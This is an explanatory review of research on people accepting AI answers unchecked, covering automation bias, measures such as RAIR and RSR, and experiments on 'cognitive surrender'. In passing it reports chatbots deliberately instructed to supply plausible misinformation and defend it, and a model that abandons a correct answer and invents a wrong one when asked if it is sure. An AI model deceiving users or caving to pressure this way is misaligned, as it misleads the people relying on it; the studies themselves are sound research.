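# Over-reliance on AI-generated answers: how often people accept them unchecked, and whether users or products are to blame

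## What counts as relying too much on an AI answer?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system or, more loosely, trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. In a standard example from 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal lawsuit in New York, filed a brief that cited six court decisions that did not exist. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had generated the citations, and the lawyers did not know they were false. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list the episode among the immediate harms of over-reliance. They add that even skilled professionals are misled by plausible output, especially when they lack the time to evaluate it.

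### Four outcomes

An AI answer can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can accept or reject it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers on systems that generate text, images or code, set out the four combinations in a grid. In simplified form it looks like this:

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
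|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance gets less attention than it deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 92%. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors may resist the model's reasoning even when it is correct. That is plausible, but the doctors may simply have put the cases to the model badly, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

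All four cells describe what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues insist on keeping this reliance (an action) separate from trust (an attitude toward the system). Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its answer into a report because the report is due in ten minutes.

The two halves of the definition given at the start can classify the same decision differently, which the grid doesn't show. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld (2023). Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes working alone and about one by always deferring to the AI. Researchers who grade reliance by outcome would count that one mistake as over-reliance. If they instead grade it by strategy, meaning whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better, deferring was sensible every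 time, including the time the AI was wrong.

Passi and colleagues think the strategy-graded view may suit generative AI better, and they seem right about the example. But applying this view requires knowing how accurate the AI is at the particular task, and hardly anyone knows that for a chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject. Most studies grade by outcome, so they measure how often people accept errors, which is different from how often people exercise bad judgment.

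### Unchecked answers and wrong answers

Headlines regularly treat unchecked acceptance and over-reliance as the same thing. Unchecked acceptance means using an AI answer without testing it against a source, another tool or one's own reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. Over-reliance, when judged by outcome, means accepting an answer that is wrong. A survey in which most people admit that they seldom check AI answers measures unchecked acceptance, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers they accepted.

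Often the sensible thing is not to check. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong answer gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always catches the error, then checking pays only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Take an assistant that is wrong one time in twenty. If a bad answer about a recipe wastes ten minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, and a two-minute check is a poor bargain. If a false citation costs a lawyer a hundred hours of repair work, the expected loss is five hours, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. (The figures are invented, but nothing turns on their exact values.)

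People seem to do a rough version of this calculation. In a statement for Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), Lev Tankelevitch of Microsoft Research said that people who view a task as low-stakes may review AI output less critically. This finding is about checking, and those people may not have accepted any errors. But the calculation depends on *p*, and people act on their own estimate of it. Someone who never checks has no good way to learn that the estimate is wrong.

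### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on over-reliance long predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with automated aids in aircraft. They found a tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, which they called automation bias. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow an automated instruction without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

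A simulator experiment with professional pilots illustrates a commission error. During the flight, the cockpit computer displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared.

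*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a more controlled test. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, and half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the screen.

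Students with the aid in this experiment did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so an imperfect aid that people over-relied on was still worth having. The students with the aid also underestimated it, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%, and all of them recalled correctly that the gauges were accurate. They therefore did not follow the aid over the gauges because of an inflated opinion of it, or at least not one they would admit to. This is a good reason to treat over-reliance as a behaviour, and to be wary of measuring it by asking people how much they trust a machine.

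*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings. Clinicians accepted the machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose an error but still make the error.

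According to the same article on prescribing, more accurate automation produces more automation bias, so clinicians become worse at catching the failures that remain. Ibrahim and colleagues expect something similar from language models, whose mistakes become harder to detect as the models improve. Even so, people can end up accepting fewer wrong answers from a better system. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share of errors that people miss rises from 50% to 90%, accepted errors fall from 5 per 100 answers to 0.9. A published figure for the share of errors people miss therefore tells readers very little about how many wrong answers people accept overall.

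*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), written for Microsoft, reviewed about 60 papers from several fields and defined over-reliance as occurring when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. The concern was partly that governments and companies were calling for human oversight of AI, which makes users "the last line of defense against AI failures", and people who accept a system's errors are poorly placed to oversee it. The 2024 review that supplied the grid above extended this work to generative AI. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) then set three design goals for teams that build AI products, based on barriers to appropriate reliance observed in multiple studies.

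### Offloading and surrender

Chatbots have raised the concern that people will stop thinking problems through, in addition to the older concern that they will miss a machine's errors. Two terms from psychology are useful here, though writers on the subject often confuse them.

Cognitive offloading is deliberately handing a mental task to a tool while still judging the result oneself. Using a calculator is the usual example. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduces the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. It adds artificial reasoning outside the head, called System 3, to the familiar division between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). In offloading, a person begins to reason, gets help from System 3, and then resumes reasoning before answering. In surrender, the person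 glances at the problem, consults System 3 and gives its answer without deliberating at any point.

An accountant might do all three in one afternoon. Asking a chatbot to total a column of figures and comparing the total with a rough estimate is offloading. Asking it whether an expense is deductible and copying the reply into a client's return without further thought is surrender. Approving a claim because the office software marks it as valid, despite a contradictory invoice on the desk, is the kind of automation bias that Mosier and Skitka studied.

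Shaw and Nave treat surrender as broader than automation bias. They describe automation bias as specific errors of omission and commission, and surrender as a general disposition to depend on the machine, which can just as easily lead to a correct answer. They also grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best available policy. Surrender therefore counts as unchecked acceptance, and it becomes over-reliance when the answer is wrong or the system does not merit the deference.

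One weakness of the concept is that it describes what happens inside a person's head. Shaw and Nave found that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, but their experiments mostly recorded the answers people gave. A participant who read a faulty explanation carefully and found it convincing would submit the same wrong answer as one who copied it without reading. The theory around the term is also disputed. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the three-system framework faces significant challenges as it stands, and defend a rival account called System 0.

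### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to judge

The pilots' false fire message was, in one respect, easy to check. It made a single claim, that there was a fire, and the pilots could compare it with five other indicators. A medical risk score is similar because it is one number, which a doctor can compare with the patient's chart. A chatbot's answer is harder to check because it might run to six paragraphs and contain thirty claims, most of them true.

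The grid of four outcomes does not fit some cases well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person can accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or accept the general direction of an answer while doubting particular facts in it. It is unclear which cell such a person belongs in. Many questions, such as whether to change careers, also have no agreed right answer to grade against. Researchers have mostly avoided the difficulty by studying tasks with one correct answer, which gives clear measurements but covers a rather narrow part of what people use chatbots for.

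Language models state invented facts as fluently and confidently as real ones. Passi and colleagues argue that when users face a lot of text that takes a lot of effort to check, they fall back on fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. The argument is reasonable, but one of the studies they base it on dates from 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that coherent and responsive language must come from a mind that understands, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may keep this impression even when they know they are talking to a computer.

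AI answers are also harder to check. When a model answers from its training alone, the user sees no source to examine and can only accept or reject the answer, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier". Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, which lowers the barrier but doesn't remove it, because the model still selects and condenses the material and may misrepresent it. Questioning the chatbot is an unreliable substitute for checking sources. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly locates the Taj Mahal but, when asked whether it is sure, apologises and says the building is in Australia. But they also cite work from 2022 suggesting that a longer conversation can help people evaluate a model's answers.

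Two questions remain. The first is how often people accept wrong AI answers, in experiments and in ordinary life, and how often the widely reported failure to check leads to an error. The second is whether users or products are the main cause. Ibrahim and colleagues name causes on both sides. Users are short of time and attention, and some don't much like thinking hard. Products give flattering, certain-sounding answers and make them easier to accept than to examine. The *Avianca* brief could support either view, because the lawyers could have looked up the six cases, but the software had made its invented cases look like genuine citations.

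## How do researchers measure whether people check?

To count how often people accept wrong AI answers, researchers have to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them. This is fairly easy in a laboratory, where researchers can choose the answers. In ordinary use, nobody marks the answers right or wrong, and much of what people do with them happens in their heads or on another screen. Researchers use five main methods to get around this. The published figures differ widely, partly because researchers count different things.

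### Planting errors

In a planted-error experiment, researchers make the AI give some wrong answers and count how many people accept them. Skitka's flight simulation, with its six false instructions, was an early example. The researchers record each participant's final answer, and they usually treat the rejection of a wrong answer as a sign that the participant checked it. Two rates summarise the results:

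- Follow rate = AI answers that people adopt ÷ AI answers that people see
- Override rate = AI answers that people reject after seeing them ÷ AI answers that people see

Both rates are hard to interpret unless researchers split them by whether the AI was right, because a 90% follow rate is good when the answers are right and bad when they are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, participants who saw advice without explanations overrode it in 40% of the cases where it was wrong.

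The two rates add up to 100% under these definitions, but published figures sometimes don't. Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, reports that participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases, participants presumably rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

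The same checking habits can look very different depending on which figure a study reports. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. People check 200 answers, including 20 of the wrong ones, and catch every error they check. They leave 80% of all answers unchecked and accept the other 80 wrong ones, which are 80% of the errors but only 8% of all answers. If half the answers had been wrong, as in some laboratory studies, people with the same habits would have accepted 400 errors, or 40% of all answers.

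The two 80% figures are equal only because these people check at random, looking at one in five of the right answers and one in five of the wrong ones. If they had some sense of which answers look doubtful, their 200 checks might cover 60 of the 100 wrong answers. They would still leave 80% of all answers unchecked, but they would accept only 40% of the wrong ones, and accepted errors would fall to 4% of all answers.

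People can also check an answer and miss the error. If the people in the original example had caught only half of the wrong answers they checked, they would have accepted 90 of the 100. Experiments that record only final answers can't distinguish a failed check from no check, which seriously weakens them as evidence that users don't check.

### Asking for a first answer

A participant who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have copied it or may have already believed it. To separate these cases, researchers record the person's own answer, show them the AI's, then let them revise and record the final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of design. In this design, checking means weighing the AI's answer against one's own, and researchers infer it from whether people accept the AI's answer when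 it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

The simplest summary is the switch fraction, which is the number of times people switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they first disagreed with it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, gets 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

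Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. One is relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the other is relative self-reliance (RSR):

- RAIR = ΣCAIR ÷ ΣCA
- RSR = ΣCSR ÷ ΣIA

The sums run over all the questions. CA stands for the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and CAIR for the CA cases where the person switched to the right answer. IA stands for the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, and CSR for the IA cases where the person kept the right answer. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always switched to the right answer in the CA cases and always kept it in the IA cases would score 1 on both.

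Both measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI began with the same answer. If both start with "fake" and the person's final answer is "fake", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) adopts the same restriction for this reason. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at first but the person ends up right, which they regard as collaboration rather than reliance. In the remaining cases, following or ignoring the advice decides whether the person ends up right.

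The invented example can be extended to include first answers. Suppose that each of the 1,000 questions has two possible answers, and that people first answered them alone:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | What people do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | All keep their answer |
| Wrong | Right | 300 | 240 switch to the AI's answer, 60 don't |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 28 switch to the AI's answer, 12 hold firm |
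| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 52 keep the shared error, 8 catch it |

RAIR is 240 ÷ 300, or 80%. RSR is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. The same 80 accepted errors now split into 28 cases where people gave up a right answer because of the AI and 52 where they would have been wrong without it.

Whether those 52 cases count as over-reliance depends on the convention. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 52 count, so people over-relied on 80% of the wrong answers. Under Schemmer's approach, only the 28 count, out of 40 opportunities, which gives 70%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the 28 by all 340 cases of initial disagreement, which gives 8% for the same behavior. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the traditional view and ten used Schemmer's approach, so two published rates of "over-reliance" may well measure different quantities.

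The example also shows why a low RSR is only part of the picture. These people would have scored 640 out of 1,000 alone, and they score 860 with the assistant. The assistant by itself scores 900. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for a person and an AI together to beat the AI, provided that nothing changes in the cases where they already agree:

- RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA and CA are the total numbers of such cases. The left side is 12 and the right side is 60, so the condition fails. Compared with always deferring to the AI, people lose far more by rejecting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones.

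Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an experiment where 200 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation kept about 72% of their right first answers when the AI was wrong (RSR), and corrected about 30% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right (RAIR). Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. This seems too generous, because participants also kept about 70% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. Keeping right and wrong answers at almost the same rate looks more like stubbornness than discernment. Only 55.5% of their first answers were right, so many of the right ones were probably lucky guesses. RSR and RAIR therefore have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues intended.

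Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked on a problem may react differently to advice and may become anchored to their first answer. Earlier research suggests that deciding alone first can reduce over-reliance, so the design may to some extent reduce the behavior it is meant to measure. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's first answer from a dataset of unaided answers instead, but this too would be an approximation.

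Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's also works poorly for studying chatbots. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, assume that people can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding, and find it hard to conceive of reliance otherwise. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own. Researchers can't usefully ask someone who wants to know what a clause in a lease means to guess first. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a long conversation has no single moment at which the advice arrives, because the chatbot's influence on wording and framing builds up from turn to turn. They suggest measuring how much of the output people adopt, for instance by counting words, and whether people achieve what they set out to do.

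### Surveys

The cheapest method is to ask people how often they check. Their answers are self-reports and depend on how each person interprets "checking". One person may mean looking up a source, and another may mean reading the answer twice.

Surveys can cover work, school and home, and they can pick up checks that people do entirely in their heads. But respondents can't report how many wrong answers they accepted, because they would probably have rejected any error they noticed. Their memories are also unreliable. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared, and people who use a chatbot twenty times a day are unlikely to recall each occasion better. Some respondents will also say they check when they don't, because they think they should.

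In one experiment, what people said about relying on AI only partly predicted what they did. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their trust in an AI system and their intention to rely on it, and the researchers then measured how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with behaviour, so they accounted for about 18% of its variation. Averages over a large group may be more informative than any one person's answer. However, the ratings concerned trust and intention, not checking, and it isn't clear whether a question about checking would predict behaviour better or worse.

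### Conversation logs and browsing records

Chatbot conversation logs show what the user and the chatbot wrote, and browsing records show which pages the user opened before and afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions when people use language models to find information. A researcher using these records might count several actions as checking, such as clicking on a cited page, running a new web search on the same subject, or asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

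A major advantage of studying chatbot records is that people are asking their own questions, for their own reasons, and mostly without thinking about researchers. But the records don't show which answers were wrong unless someone grades them, and grading is difficult when the user's purpose is unknown. They also usually don't show what the user did with the answer. A person who reads a chatbot's legal advice and closes the window may have acted on it, ignored it or called a solicitor.

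Each possible sign of checking is ambiguous. A click on a source doesn't prove that the person read it, as the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in electronic prescribing suggests. Someone who doesn't doubt the answer may open a cited page just to learn more, and a user who knows the subject well may spot an error without clicking on anything. Click counts can therefore overstate or understate checking, although they are probably useful for comparing two versions of the same product.

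### Mouse and keyboard traces

Some researchers also record what people do with the text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot built on GPT-4, which had been instructed to supply plausible misinformation and stand by it when challenged.

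Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's material contained 11 planted errors for the summary and 20 for the trip, such as false admission prices. The over-reliance score for these two tasks was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared how far each person's answers were from an expert ranking with and without the chatbot.

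A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting and deleting. It logged any pause of more than three seconds as idleness, and it noted when people left the chatbot's window, which could mean that they were consulting something else. Liu and colleagues then cut each session into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches together. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their tests of consistency, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance scores. From these they drew five patterns that went with heavy reliance:

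- People copied and pasted often. While planning the trip, heavy reliers did so five or six times a minute, usually with whole paragraphs that they left unedited. Light reliers did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- They skipped the careful reading of the task with which many light reliers began. That opening never appeared in a group with high scores.
- They went back to the chatbot for each step. In the ranking task, heavy reliers consulted it before placing each item, whereas light reliers read its answer and then finished the list on their own.
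- They moved around the page coarsely, scrolling fast to an obvious spot and pasting a long block of text. Light reliers placed the cursor at particular words and changed them.
- They hesitated and then gave in. Nine participants paused during the ranking task, typed and deleted messages to the chatbot, questioned it and eventually accepted its answer. One of them reported that "it convinced me".

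The last pattern is a problem for researchers who use conversation logs, because they could easily count those follow-up questions as verification. In this study, the questions were associated with accepting errors. The chatbot was instructed never to back down, which may have made questioning it less useful than usual.

None of the five patterns emerged in all three tasks. Pasting unedited paragraphs is also very close to what the score measures, because someone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error has put that error in their work, so the link between the two is less surprising than it sounds. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that people needed the chatbot to finish in time, and told them to use it. They acknowledge that time pressure could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. The patterns could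 help designers decide when to prompt a user to check, but they are far from a reliable test of whether someone has checked.

### How laboratory conditions affect the figures

Many participants in these experiments have little reason to care whether they are right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that recruited crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for money. Of the 88 that described the pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. A worker on a flat fee loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and earns more per hour by accepting it quickly. For that worker, the loss *L* in the previous section's calculation is close to zero, so checking is almost never worthwhile.

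According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. Because they received both together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the money, but it does suggest that experiments without incentives overstate how often people accept errors when something is at stake. Those experiments may still be a fair guide to how people treat answers to trivial questions, which they also often ask chatbots.

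The participants are also rarely experts. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. A novice who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have tried to check it but lacked the knowledge. We can't tell from novices' results how often a doctor would make the same mistake. Doctors might make it less often because they know more, or more often if they have a long queue of patients.

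Long experiments may make people careless. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with one wrong AI answer in every block of five. As the series went on, people generally spent less time on each task, and their rate of agreement with the wrong answers rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block. Boredom is the obvious explanation, but people may instead have come to trust the AI. To find out which, the researchers let some participants do the tasks in ten short sessions. This didn't reduce over-reliance, but those participants complained about the number of sessions, so the cause remains unclear.

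Artificial error rates can distort results more subtly. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that half of the answers people saw were wrong. This is sensible, because an experiment with very few errors would need a huge number of participants to measure how people respond to them. But it makes accepted errors look far more common than they would be in use, as the jump from 8% to 40% in the invented example shows. Participants who notice that the AI is often wrong may also become suspicious and reject more of its answers. Since people tend to check accurate systems less, a laboratory experiment might even underestimate how often people follow wrong answers from a chatbot that is nearly always right. Researchers therefore can't correct for an artificial error rate by arithmetic alone.

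Experimenters also often restrict outside help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, prohibited participants from using generative AI. Such rules keep outside help from affecting the results, but they also stop participants from putting the same question to another chatbot, as they could at home. When participants can't consult any outside source, the experiment measures whether they can spot an error from memory and reasoning. Many people who would miss the error that way could find it with a two-minute search. Liu and colleagues gave participants a search engine, but the 15-minute limit left little time to use it.

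Some checking leaves no trace under any method. A chemist who reads that water boils at 50°C at sea level will reject the claim without a click or a pause. Other people look things up on their phones or ask the person at the next desk. Logs of one browser or one chatbot don't record any of these checks, so the share of answers with no recorded check is best read as an upper limit on the share that nobody checked, and only if every recorded click was a check.

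## How often do people follow wrong AI answers in experiments?

In an experiment that Shaw and Nave reported in January 2026, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. It was the first of three studies, in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers in total. The 80% figure applies to a narrow situation, and experiments with other tasks and conditions have produced rates as low as 21%.

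### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

All three studies used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question, which they could ask anything or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

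People opened the chat on a little over half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was giving right answers and 31.5% when it was giving wrong ones. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

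Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people without it. This is because the gain from right answers (25 points) was larger than the loss from wrong ones (14 points). If people had treated the chatbot the same way at any error rate, it would have lowered their scores only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

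### What the 80% counts

The 79.8% covers only the trials in which people opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the trials where the chatbot would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such trials (0.528 × 0.798). The 79.8% measures how often people follow a wrong answer once they have asked a chatbot, while the 42% is better for estimating how far errors spread when a chatbot is merely available. Neither figure shows what would have happened if everyone had opened the chat, because the people who chose to open it may have been less sure of the answer than those who didn't.

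A more serious problem is that the planted error was also the mistake many people make unaided. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" anyway counts as having followed the chatbot when it gives the same answer. Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for an answer before they saw the chatbot's, so they can't separate these people from those who gave up a right answer.

The comparison with people working alone gives a better idea of the harm. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. That average covers all the wrong-answer trials, but people opened the chat in 53% of them. If the chatbot made no difference in the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points in the trials where people opened it. So for every 100 wrong answers people asked for, they followed about 80 but lost only about 27 correct solutions. In most of the remaining cases they would probably have been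 wrong anyway.

Those remaining cases still matter, because a person who hears a chatbot confirm a false belief has missed a chance to be corrected and may well become more certain. But this is a different harm from being talked out of the truth, and a headline figure of people following 80% of wrong answers combines the two.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people in a hurry copy the chatbot's answers more often. Of its 485 participants, 228 had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made little difference to how often they followed wrong answers (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit), and they opened the chat slightly less often. The limit mainly affected their own reasoning. On a question without the chatbot, 32.6% of the hurried participants were right, compared with 46.9% of the others.

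People with a time limit therefore had more to gain from the chatbot when it was right. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the analysis that pools all three studies, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% across the three studies. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal follow rates in Study 2. It is probably safest to conclude that a deadline makes people less able to correct a wrong answer, whether or not it makes them more willing to accept one.

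In Study 3, which had 450 participants, combining a bonus with immediate feedback raised the override rate for wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. The follow rate for right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%. Participants therefore got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its right answers too.

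Even so, the doubled override rate exaggerates the improvement, because the bonus and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general. The share who were right without the chatbot rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong answers therefore left people about 12 points below their unaided level in the ordinary condition, and about 19 points below it with the bonus and feedback. People in the second group solved more puzzles on their own, so they had more right answers to lose. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the difference between 12 and 19 may be noise, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less harm.

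The pooled follow rate for wrong answers, 73.2%, covers all of these conditions. With the bonus and feedback, it was 57.9%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without the bonus. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

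When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, which shows that people could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant deserved their trust. People relied heavily on the assistant at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. Because the assistant could argue for either side in the fifth conversation, these figures do not exactly measure how often people follow wrong answers.

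People rarely get this kind of feedback outside a laboratory. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code may learn within seconds that it fails, but someone who asks about a medicine's side effects or the causes of a war may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer a question, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some had access to an AI model's answer and others did not.

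The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer and the share they got right. The first figure in each pair is for people without AI, and the second is for people with it.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
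| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: same, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In every version, people with AI almost stopped answering "I don't know". When no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured it, so the AI's answers replaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In Experiment 2, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, although people with AI were right only a tenth of the time.

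In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With money at stake, they asked for AI advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Experiment 3, down from 5.3) and got more questions right. They also declined somewhat more often in Experiments 3 and 4, which showed a reminder of the stakes with every question. But they still declined far less often than people without AI.

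Under that payment rule, people should expect to gain from answering only when they are more than 50% sure. The people with AI in Experiment 2 were right on 17% of questions, declined 2% and were wrong on 81%, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. The people without AI lost about 8 cents. Neither group declined as often as it should have.

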